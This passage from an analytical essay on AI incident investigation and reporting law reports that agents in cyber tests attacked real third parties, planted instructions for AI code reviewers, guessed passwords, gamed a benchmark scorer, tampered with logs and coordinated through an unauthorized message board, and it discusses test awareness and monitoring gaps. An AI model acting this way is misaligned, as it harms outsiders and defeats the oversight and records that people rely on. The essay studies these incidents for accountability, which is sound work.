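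AISI had also set no limits on what the agents could do online. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI's acknowledgement, in its technical report, that it had not "explicitly told" the agents what was prohibited there. The task listed forbidden systems, but they were all part of the exercise. The operator prompt also included the advice "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". A human security tester would be unlikely to take that as permission to deceive a stranger. AISI writes that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed to be told this.

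Monitoring was also weak, as AISI had no monitor watching the exercises as they ran. On July 28, up to three days after the misbehaviour began, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. A dedicated monitor might have blocked the action or ended the attack much sooner, though it could not have changed what the model first proposed. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported.

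### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

AISI was outside Anthropic, but it had designed the test, so it had its own interest in how much blame fell on the model. Its main evidence about the model comes from experiments that other people with the same access could repeat. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe the procedure:

1. They cut the transcript of the worst run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and had the usual compaction process summarize the work so far.
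2. They corrected words in the summary such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people as simulated.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications. These stated, for example, that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that the attack would affect real people.
4. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated tool results. Separately, they asked it questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.
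5. They had Claude Opus 5 classify each continuation.

They ran this 25 times per model at each of nine levels of clarification. From about four clarifications onward, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. If its true rate of continuing were below 89%, the chance of it continuing in all 25 runs would be less than 5%.

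The researchers then added a section whose heading included "DO NOT ATTACK", which named the accounts involved and described them as real third parties. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably find those three runs concerning, but the other 22 are just as important for attribution. The prohibition lowered the attack rate from 100% to 12%, after sixteen facts had not lowered it at all. Anthropic found a similar pattern in Opus 4.7, which responded much more to a ban than to evidence that a company was real. So the missing limits in AISI's instructions probably mattered.

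It is harder to say how much they mattered. AISI could not have written that prohibition in advance, because nobody knew which stranger the model would choose. The prohibition also came last in the summary. A general rule against touching outside systems, placed at the start of a long run, might have had a weaker effect.

The replays also start after Mythos 5 had created a fake account and begun the attack, and the edited summary still listed submitting the code among the next steps. The 100% therefore measures how readily the model continued an attack, not how readily it would start one. The researchers also counted preparing an attack without carrying it out as "continuing".

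### Answers that did not match actions

Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Still, an investigator who had only questioned these models would have concluded that they understood the harm, and might have expected them to stop.

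The models often gave poor arguments when asked whether the maintainer was real, and the team listed 15 kinds of invalid justification. The most common was that a file of instructions for Claude in the project was a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the exercise's designers, although many human developers keep such a file. Another was that dates in 2026 were evidence of a simulation, although the year was 2026. Some answers were circular because they relied on the assumption that the attack was part of the exercise to show that its target was too.

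Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on. Opus 5 reviewed the tool results from 25 of these runs and judged that they were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in one. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic calls essentially the same thing biased reasoning.

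Summarized chains of thought may mislead investigators. When the team ran the replays with summaries, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue, as did the original transcript. The researchers think these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An operator with only the summaries could easily attribute to the agent an objection it never raised. AISI had the full chain of thought for every model it analysed.

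### Anthropic's assessment of the same runs

Anthropic published its assessment on the same day, October 23. The two organizations shared findings and agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts. AISI's replays concentrated on the worst run, while Anthropic also examined the other eight in which Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of those eight, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. Anthropic rated the attack on the maintainer about as serious as Mythos 5's earlier publication of a malicious package, but somewhat less of a departure from the task because the model had tried permitted methods first.

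XenoSpectrum also reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of the eight runs. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's August report, in which AISI wrote that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox (the isolated test environment) or attack AISI's systems. Both accounts could be true if AISI did not count that computer as one of its own systems or the guesses as an attempt to escape. Otherwise, the provider's review found something that the operator's first review had missed or judged differently.

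The assessments agree on the main points. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared and that newer models attacked much less.

### Why did newer models attack less?

AISI also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each model began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity exercise, and Opus 5 simulated the environment. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

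| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more context. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but their reasons differed. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have attacked.

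XenoSpectrum presents Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about why the newer Claude models did better. By its account, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they "cannot confidently attribute" the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models were also more aware that they were being tested. As stated, these positions are compatible, since Anthropic suggests only that training may have helped and AISI doesn't rule out test awareness as another cause.

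The concern about awareness is a real one. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. But a rough calculation suggests how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose that a newer model is just as willing to attack as Mythos 5, except that it never attacks when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes the test in a share $q$ of the runs that would otherwise end in an attack, its attack rate is

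$$0.60\,(1-q).$$

To match Opus 5's rate of 1%, $q$ would have to be about 98%, and to match Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, it would have to be 99.5%. The model would have to recognize the test in almost every run where doing so mattered, and so in at least 59% of all runs.

Anthropic's measurements from a different set of tests are lower. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the share of transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. This is some evidence that the newer models really were less willing to attack, though it isn't conclusive because AISI's scenarios may have been easier to recognize. A better test would be to suppress a model's awareness and see whether it attacks more. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on its latest model,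 Mythos 5.2, gives little or no estimate of that effect.

Even a real improvement may hold only under some conditions. Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in AISI's scenarios, but it took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs in Anthropic's replication.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face also began with a cybersecurity test, this time one of OpenAI's. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, examined the break-in for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, took no payment from the company.

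Summarizing the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents took four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout the ExploitGym test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, sometimes trying to tamper with logs as part of the effort. From July 7 to 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes coordinated through an unauthorized shared message board.

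These facts suggest that the model was not the only cause. The models proposed the cheating and the break-in, but the sandboxes failed to keep the agents apart, and the coordination lasted for days before it ended. Because the agents shared a message board, a single transcript is also a poor guide to why an agent acted as it did. Vaid's experiments showed that an agent can become far more likely to cheat after seeing another agent cheat successfully. An investigator would therefore need to know which posts each agent had read before it acted. At least one agent declined to take part, so the posts alone did not determine how the agents behaved.

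The attempts to tamper with logs are a reason to compare OpenAI's records with ones the agents could not reach. Hugging Face had its own logs, which its staff used to reconstruct roughly 17,600 attack actions. Those logs show what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not what they had read or reasoned beforehand.

The dates an investigation covers also affect what it can find. OpenAI put the start of the incident at July 7, while The Decoder puts it at July 9. An investigator who received only the records from July 9 onwards would miss two days of messages between the agents. Wijk and colleagues looked at the period from June 26, which gave them a better chance of finding how the behaviour started.

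Their investigation examined what the agents did and how they reasoned, but it could not trace that behaviour to a cause in training. Järviniemi and colleagues cite cases in which models from Meta and Google also attacked real targets. Since four companies were affected, a peculiarity of one company's training is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Similar training methods could explain it, as could similar tests that had hard tasks, weak isolation and safeguards switched off.

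### What the investigators could use

After the Hugging Face investigation, METR set out what an independent search for root causes would require. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and have permission to run classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents had occurred in training. For a more thorough investigation, METR would also like ablation tests, in which the company removes parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

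No outside investigation in 2026 is known to have had all of this. The table compares AISI's investigation with METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The last two rows show how METR's terms have varied, though they don't describe incident investigations.

| Investigation | Access | Main limit | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, on its own incident | Unredacted transcripts; its own test systems; all the models, with full chains of thought; discussions with Anthropic's researchers | No detailed information about training | AISI published its own report |
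| METR and Redwood, on the Hugging Face break-in | Work on OpenAI's premises | Six days in total | OpenAI could redact; the investigators disclosed whether this affected their conclusions |
| METR, on Anthropic's four incidents | Transcripts, including some from outside the incident period; staff free to share confidential information | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend | No findings public so far |
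| METR, on part of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic's internal report | No other internal evidence | Anthropic could redact or veto, but did neither |
| METR, on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Confidential evidence from inside the company | Readers cannot see most of the key evidence | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

AISI had the most useful access for separating the model's effect from that of its instructions, because it could rerun the models and change one thing at a time. But it could not trace the behavior back to training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task, but they lacked the training data and experiments to test this. Anthropic could test such ideas, as it did by retraining Mythos 5 from a midpoint. For now, outsiders largely have to trust the reported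 results of those experiments.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could not have read the work of 1,200 agents in that time, so they would have had to rely on samples and software. With so many transcripts, being free to choose which ones to read matters nearly as much as being allowed to read them.

Good access is of limited use to the public if investigators can't publish what they found. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a reader would not normally learn of a review that a company had blocked. METR had better terms in one respect for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it could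 disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports them.

When access depends on a company's consent, the company can also reduce it after an embarrassing result. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incidents, and that AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had a legitimate safety reason to pause tests in which its models had attacked strangers. AISI tested Mythos 5.1 in time for its October report, but testing after release comes too late to prevent harm from the model's first weeks of use.

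METR does not appear to have published its review of Anthropic's four incidents, although the first eight weeks of the agreement would have ended by early November. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts and related access for an independent review, in which METR could examine the test's faulty prompts and missing limits as closely as AISI examined Mythos 5.

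## What do incident-reporting rules collect, and what would they need?

METR could investigate OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed. A reporting law requires a company to tell an authority about certain incidents, and the company can face a fine if it doesn't. Several such laws now cover AI, but lawmakers designed them mainly to alert authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the aims of the European rules as early warning, clear accountability, timely corrective action and public trust. Knowing that an AI system was involved is often enough for those aims. Working out whether the model or the scaffold failed takes much more information, which companies may delete before anyone asks for it.

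### Who has to report

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act's term for the company that sells such a system is "provider", even when a different company trained the model inside it, so *system provider* is a less confusing name. A business that uses the system is a *deployer*, roughly an operator.

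Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers can rely on the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

Two American states have their own laws for "frontier developers," the companies that train the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

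| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | System provider, to the national authority where the incident occurred | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
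| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Model provider, to the AI Office | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
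| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, to the state | Much as in California | 72 hours |

The rules differ most in what a report has to contain. Article 73 sets deadlines and allows an incomplete first report, but it doesn't list required contents. California requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could meet these requirements without naming a scaffold, a tool or an operator prompt.

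The code of practice is much more demanding. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which called for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", a description of the outputs that led to the incident, and the factors that contributed to them. The final version kept these requirements and added the inputs to the model and any failure of its safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* reports that on November 4, 2025, the Commission issued a form with matching fields. The code is the only one of the four regimes that calls for anything close to attribution, but the company that must report is the model provider, which usually knows least about the tools and the environment.

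### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, postponed many of the rules that the reporting duties rely on but left the duties themselves unchanged. The logging duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as lifts. Older systems are exempt from these duties unless their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

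The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, so the article has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the amendment did postpone the article that defines "high-risk", so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and that it has nothing to report. Article 55 does not have this problem because it does not use the high-risk category.

The official guidance is also unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2025, and the draft appeared that September. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have published one.

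### Six months of logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, but each must keep only the logs under its own control.

That condition leaves out the records that matter most for judging the model. When a company builds a high-risk system on another company's model, neither the system provider nor the deployer has to keep the model provider's copy of each input and output, because neither controls it. The logging duty does not bind the model provider either, so it can go on deleting its copies after 30 days, or keep none under a zero data retention agreement.

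Article 12 is also vague about which events to record. It mentions events that help identify risks and monitor the system after its release, but it lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In the hotel case, a firm could log only that the model requested a tool and the shell ran without an error, and argue that this meets the duty because it is an automatic record of events. That log would not show whether the parser shortened a correct command, as in run A, or the model wrote the wrong one, as in run B.

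Suppliers may have to provide more by contract. Under Article 25, which the Omnibus also amended, a company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system provider what information, technical access and help it will give. Lawyers could use such an agreement to secure the model provider's logs after an incident. Makers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.

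### How much causation a report needs

Under Article 73, a system provider may have to report an incident before an investigation is finished. It must report once it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any event within 15 days of someone becoming aware of the incident.

The European Commission's draft explains the causal link with a but-for test, under which a malfunction counts as a cause if the specific harm would not have happened without it. The test works better for the AI system as a whole than for its separate layers. In the earlier example of the leaked password, the model and the scaffold each exposed the password, so neither was a but-for cause. But both belong to the same AI system, and the leak would not have happened if that system had worked properly. The test fails again when the other sufficient cause lies outside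 the system, for example if a colleague had posted the same password that morning.

Another part of the draft gives the reporting company too much say. It exempts harms that resulted from unexpected use or unexpected errors by the system's users. A scaffold maker could therefore blame the customer's operator prompt and decide that it has nothing to report, which would settle the main question of attribution before any authority knew the cause was in doubt.

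### The deleted database in Brussels and Sacramento

Suppose the hotel-booking firm is in the EU and its coding agent combines one company's model with another company's scaffold. Fixing sign-in tests is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not apply. Article 55 might apply if the loss counted as serious harm to property. The draft guidance was written for Article 73 but interprets the same definition. Its factors are whether the owner can still use the property, whether the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price, and whether the owner can restore the property. It does not explain how to apply a purchase price to a database. A firm that could restore its database from a good backup would probably have suffered no serious harm.

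Even if it had, the model provider might never learn of it, because its own records of run A look harmless.

California's law would not apply either. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage), and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. The law most likely to require a report is the EU's data protection regulation, because losing customers' records can be a personal data breach. Companies must report such a breach within 72 hours. The report covers the people and data affected and the company's response, but it doesn't have to include the version of the model or scaffold.

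To see what the AI rules would collect if they applied, we can assume that the agent was high-risk, the harm was serious enough for both regimes, and the EU's logging duties were in force.

| Layer | Article 73 report | SB 53 report | What could be gone before the authority asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name, if the system provider includes it | A short description from its developer | Access to the exact version, if the provider retires it |
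| Serving layer | Nothing required | Nothing required | Inputs, outputs and routing, often after 30 days |
| Scaffold | A description from its maker | Nothing required | Any context it never logged; its logs after six months |
| Operator prompt | Nothing required | Nothing required | The old text, as soon as someone edits it |
| Tools | Nothing required | Nothing required | Access logs, whenever the host chooses |
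| Environment | The harm | The harm | The damaged state, once the firm restores a backup |

The authority can ask for more than the report contains, but the deadlines make this a race. Suppose the firm notices the loss $d$ days after the model call. The system provider has up to 15 days to report, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If both use all their time, the authority may not ask the model provider for its copy until day

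$$d + 15 + 7 = d + 22.$$

A copy kept for 30 days will still exist only if $d$ is no more than 8.

Article 73 offers some protection for evidence. After a report, the system provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. The draft guidance counts software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and edited log files as alterations. But the rule does not require the provider to preserve evidence, does not clearly cover logs that expire on schedule, and applies only to the system provider.

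The Omnibus gave the AI Office the stronger power to order companies, for certain systems, to keep all the data and documents it considers necessary and to provide access to the system and explanations of it. The Office can also inspect business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and appoint outside experts. These powers come close to the access METR asked for, but the inspections are limited to premises in the Union, and the main offices of OpenAI and Anthropic are in the United States.

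With some exceptions, the powers cover systems whose maker also developed the model, such as Claude running in Claude Code. They also cover systems in very large online platforms and search engines. They would not normally cover Claude running in Cursor, the combination that deleted the PocketOS database. Attribution is hardest for agents built by several companies, and national authorities usually still supervise those systems. Whoever issues an order also has to know about the incident already. A national authority that suspects a violation by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to decide whether it will.

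### Do the rules cover incidents during testing?

The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. It does not exclude testing "in real world conditions", but it defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a simulated exercise does not fit that definition well.

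The European Union's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports a broader reading that includes tests. Under it, providers should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Another argument for the broader reading is practical: developers switch off safeguards and set attack tasks in tests, so a rule that ignored tests would miss some of the most dangerous runs.

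The exclusion may not cover every run, because it ends when a model goes on the market. It would apply more easily to Anthropic's internal research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 than to a model that customers could already buy. Whether it covers a run could therefore depend on the run's date and the exact build of the model, which only the companies' records can establish.

The Commission has started to test its powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the requests sent to leading providers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Answers on security and monitoring would help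 to explain why the barriers failed more than why the models went through them.

Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU. They also said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

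Google has also disclosed a similar case, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission may struggle to examine the technical details of all these cases, since its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

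### What the OECD and public databases collect

Public databases cover many incidents that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database, AVID and AIAAIC take reports from the press or volunteers, and the OECD's monitor relies on news articles. These databases can show which kinds of harm are becoming more common and in which industries. Ezell and colleagues found that they lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, because those who hold such records have little reason to publish them.

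The causes these databases list can therefore be very broad. In one entry, about a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, the technical cause is classified as "distributional bias". That could mean unrepresentative training data or bad instructions to the people who rated the model's answers, and each would need a different fix. Ezell and colleagues also cite a comparison of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, but a database that recorded only the vehicle, the injury and a general technical cause could describe both the same way.

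The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is meant to make reports from different countries comparable. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and includes optional fields on the model, its inputs and its task. The European Commission wants its rules to align with the framework. Standard fields make incidents easier to count, but they don't correct errors in the reports. For example, the OECD monitor's entry on PocketOS lists a loss of backups that Railway disputes. A database would be far more useful for studying causes if its entries could be updated after an investigation and readers could see what had changed.

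### The state of every layer

An investigator first needs to know what was running. Ezell and colleagues want each report to give the model's version and settings, along with each tool's version, what it allowed the agent to do and what access it required. If a tool's instructions are public, the report should link to an archived copy from the time of the incident. Such a copy would have helped in the PocketOS case, where the documentation might have misled an agent.

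A first report doesn't need to contain prompts or scaffold code, which companies will object are trade secrets. It can give a version number and a hash of each file, so that an investigator can check later that the company has produced the right version. The files can stay with the company until someone needs them. Under the Omnibus, a company under investigation can see the AI Office's file, but other companies can ask the AI Office to protect their business secrets, and the AI Office sets the terms if the companies disagree. In California, the incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

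### A preservation duty that starts with the notice

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. But a developer cannot extend the period for an incident it hasn't heard about. The law could make the first notice of an incident start a duty to preserve the logs, without waiting for an authority to order it.

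Under the draft guidance, a deployer must already inform the system provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. If the system provider also had to pass the notice to the model provider and the tools' hosts within another day, each could suspend deletion of its own records. In the hotel case, everyone would have frozen their copies two days after the firm noticed the loss. The 30-day copy would then survive if the firm noticed the loss within 28 days, instead of 8.

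Keeping more data raises good privacy objections, but a preservation duty could be narrow. It would cover only the affected sessions and the records of which build and server handled them, and it would lapse after a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, unless an authority renewed it. Nobody would have to read the text. Limiting each notice to the sender's own sessions would also prevent a competitor or a stranger from using false notices to force a company to store other people's conversations. If a customer had a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider would still have nothing to preserve. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who can have such agreements, mainly to reduce misuse. A less drastic option would be to require customers with these agreements to keep their own copies.

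Small operators may worry about the cost, most of which is the staff time needed to work out what happened, redact personal data and fill in forms for several authorities. Storage is cheap, since the 100-step agent in the earlier example sends the model about 10 million tokens in all, or roughly 40 megabytes of text even before removing the repetition. Scaffold makers could build an export function that collects the versions, settings and trace of a run into one sealed file. The Omnibus already lets small companies submit simplified technical documentation, and the same approach would suit incident reports.

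### Two reports with one number

When different companies own the layers, none of them can describe the whole incident alone. The table shows what two honest reports on run A might contain if the scaffold had kept only the parsed command.

| | Scaffold maker's report | Model provider's report |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident number | 0417 | 0417 |
| Request identifier | req-88 | req-88 |
| Version | Scaffold 3.2 | Model build 7 |
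| Command on record | `dropdb bookings` | `dropdb bookings-test` |
| Company's first finding | The model named the wrong database | No fault found |

A reader with only the scaffold maker's report would blame the model, while one with only the model provider's report would wonder whether anything had gone wrong. A reader with both can quickly see that the command changed after it left the provider, and the request identifier shows that the two reports describe the same call.

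Under the current AI Act, these reports could easily go to different bodies, the scaffold maker's to a national authority under Article 73 and the model provider's to the AI Office under Article 55. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could eventually have both reports, but Article 73 does not require them to share a number or even name the other company. One of the easiest improvements would be to issue a shared identifier with the first notice and attach it to everything that follows. Authorities could then also link the hotels' data protection report to the same file.

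### Access to the retired model

An investigator can't tell from logs alone how often the model would have made the same choice, or whether a different prompt would have prevented it. To find out, they have to run the original model again. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators access to the same model version and runtime environment, through visits to the company's premises or special interfaces that expose some of the model's internals.

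No rule described here requires a provider to keep a retired model so that incidents can be replayed. Storing the weights costs little compared with keeping the model available to customers, but they are of limited use without the matching serving software and settings. Providers could reasonably archive all three and load them only when an investigator needs a replay. They will not want to hand over weights worth billions of dollars, and they shouldn't have to. The investigator can write the edits and the grading rule, the provider can run them on its own servers, and an outside observer can check that the archived hash matches the one in the incident report. This is less satisfactory than independent access if the provider is suspected of tampering, but much better than testing a successor model.

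### Findings that can change

A two-week deadline is suitable for an alert but usually too short to determine whether the model or the scaffold caused an incident. If Anthropic had owed a report 15 days after finding its first three incidents, the report would have given the July account. The revised assessment came 47 days after the discovery.

Signatories to the code of practice send a first report, update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 73 allows an incomplete report followed by a complete one, but has no procedure for correcting the complete one. California lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require them to.

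A better form would separate facts, which should rarely change, from findings, which often will. For each layer, it could give the current finding, the evidence for it, and the test that might overturn it. In July, for example, Anthropic could have written that the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation had not yet been tested with edited replays. Readers would then have known how much weight to give Anthropic's first conclusion.

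### An investigator like an air-accident board

Companies would still be investigating themselves unless others could use these records. Ezell and colleagues cite aviation and finance as models for governments that want to build secure reporting systems, require companies to keep key data, and develop the technical skill to investigate causes. Aviation's accident investigations are the more relevant model. Under international rules, their sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators take custody of the flight recorders, publish preliminary facts within about a month, and reopen a case if significant new evidence appears.

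The US National Transportation Safety Board also has a useful way of handling expertise that is split among organizations. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and others to join an investigation as parties. They supply engineers and documents, but the board directs the work and writes the conclusions. An AI board could bring together the model provider, the scaffold maker and the operator to work from one set of records. In the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, that would have included Irregular, which built the exercises.

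The comparison with aviation is limited because aviation has relatively few serious accidents and uses standard recorders, whereas agents run in enormous numbers on software that changes weekly. A board could investigate only a small selection of incidents, chosen because they were severe or seemed likely to happen again. It would also need staff who can run replays and examine training data, and most of those people work for the companies it would investigate. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators with legal access to confidential data may lack the expertise to analyse it. They also want some public check on investigations that few people can see, such as partial release of the data or periodic reports on trends. California has chosen periodic reports and requires its emergency office to publish anonymized summaries each year, starting in 2027.

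Companies may still not report incidents because they fear lawsuits. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages firms from even documenting them. The Commission has tried to reassure providers of general-purpose models that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That helps only a little, because a claimant could still try to use the facts in the report.

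American aviation law has a more useful rule. Parties to a lawsuit can use the facts the safety board's investigators gathered as evidence, but not the board's conclusions about the cause of the accident. Under the same rule, the hotels in the hotel case could prove in court that the parser shortened the command, but could not use the board's opinion on how much that mattered. An engineer at the scaffold company could then speculate frankly about the parser without helping the claimant build a case. The protection should not cover a company that deletes the trace after receiving a notice, because silence would otherwise remain the safer choice.
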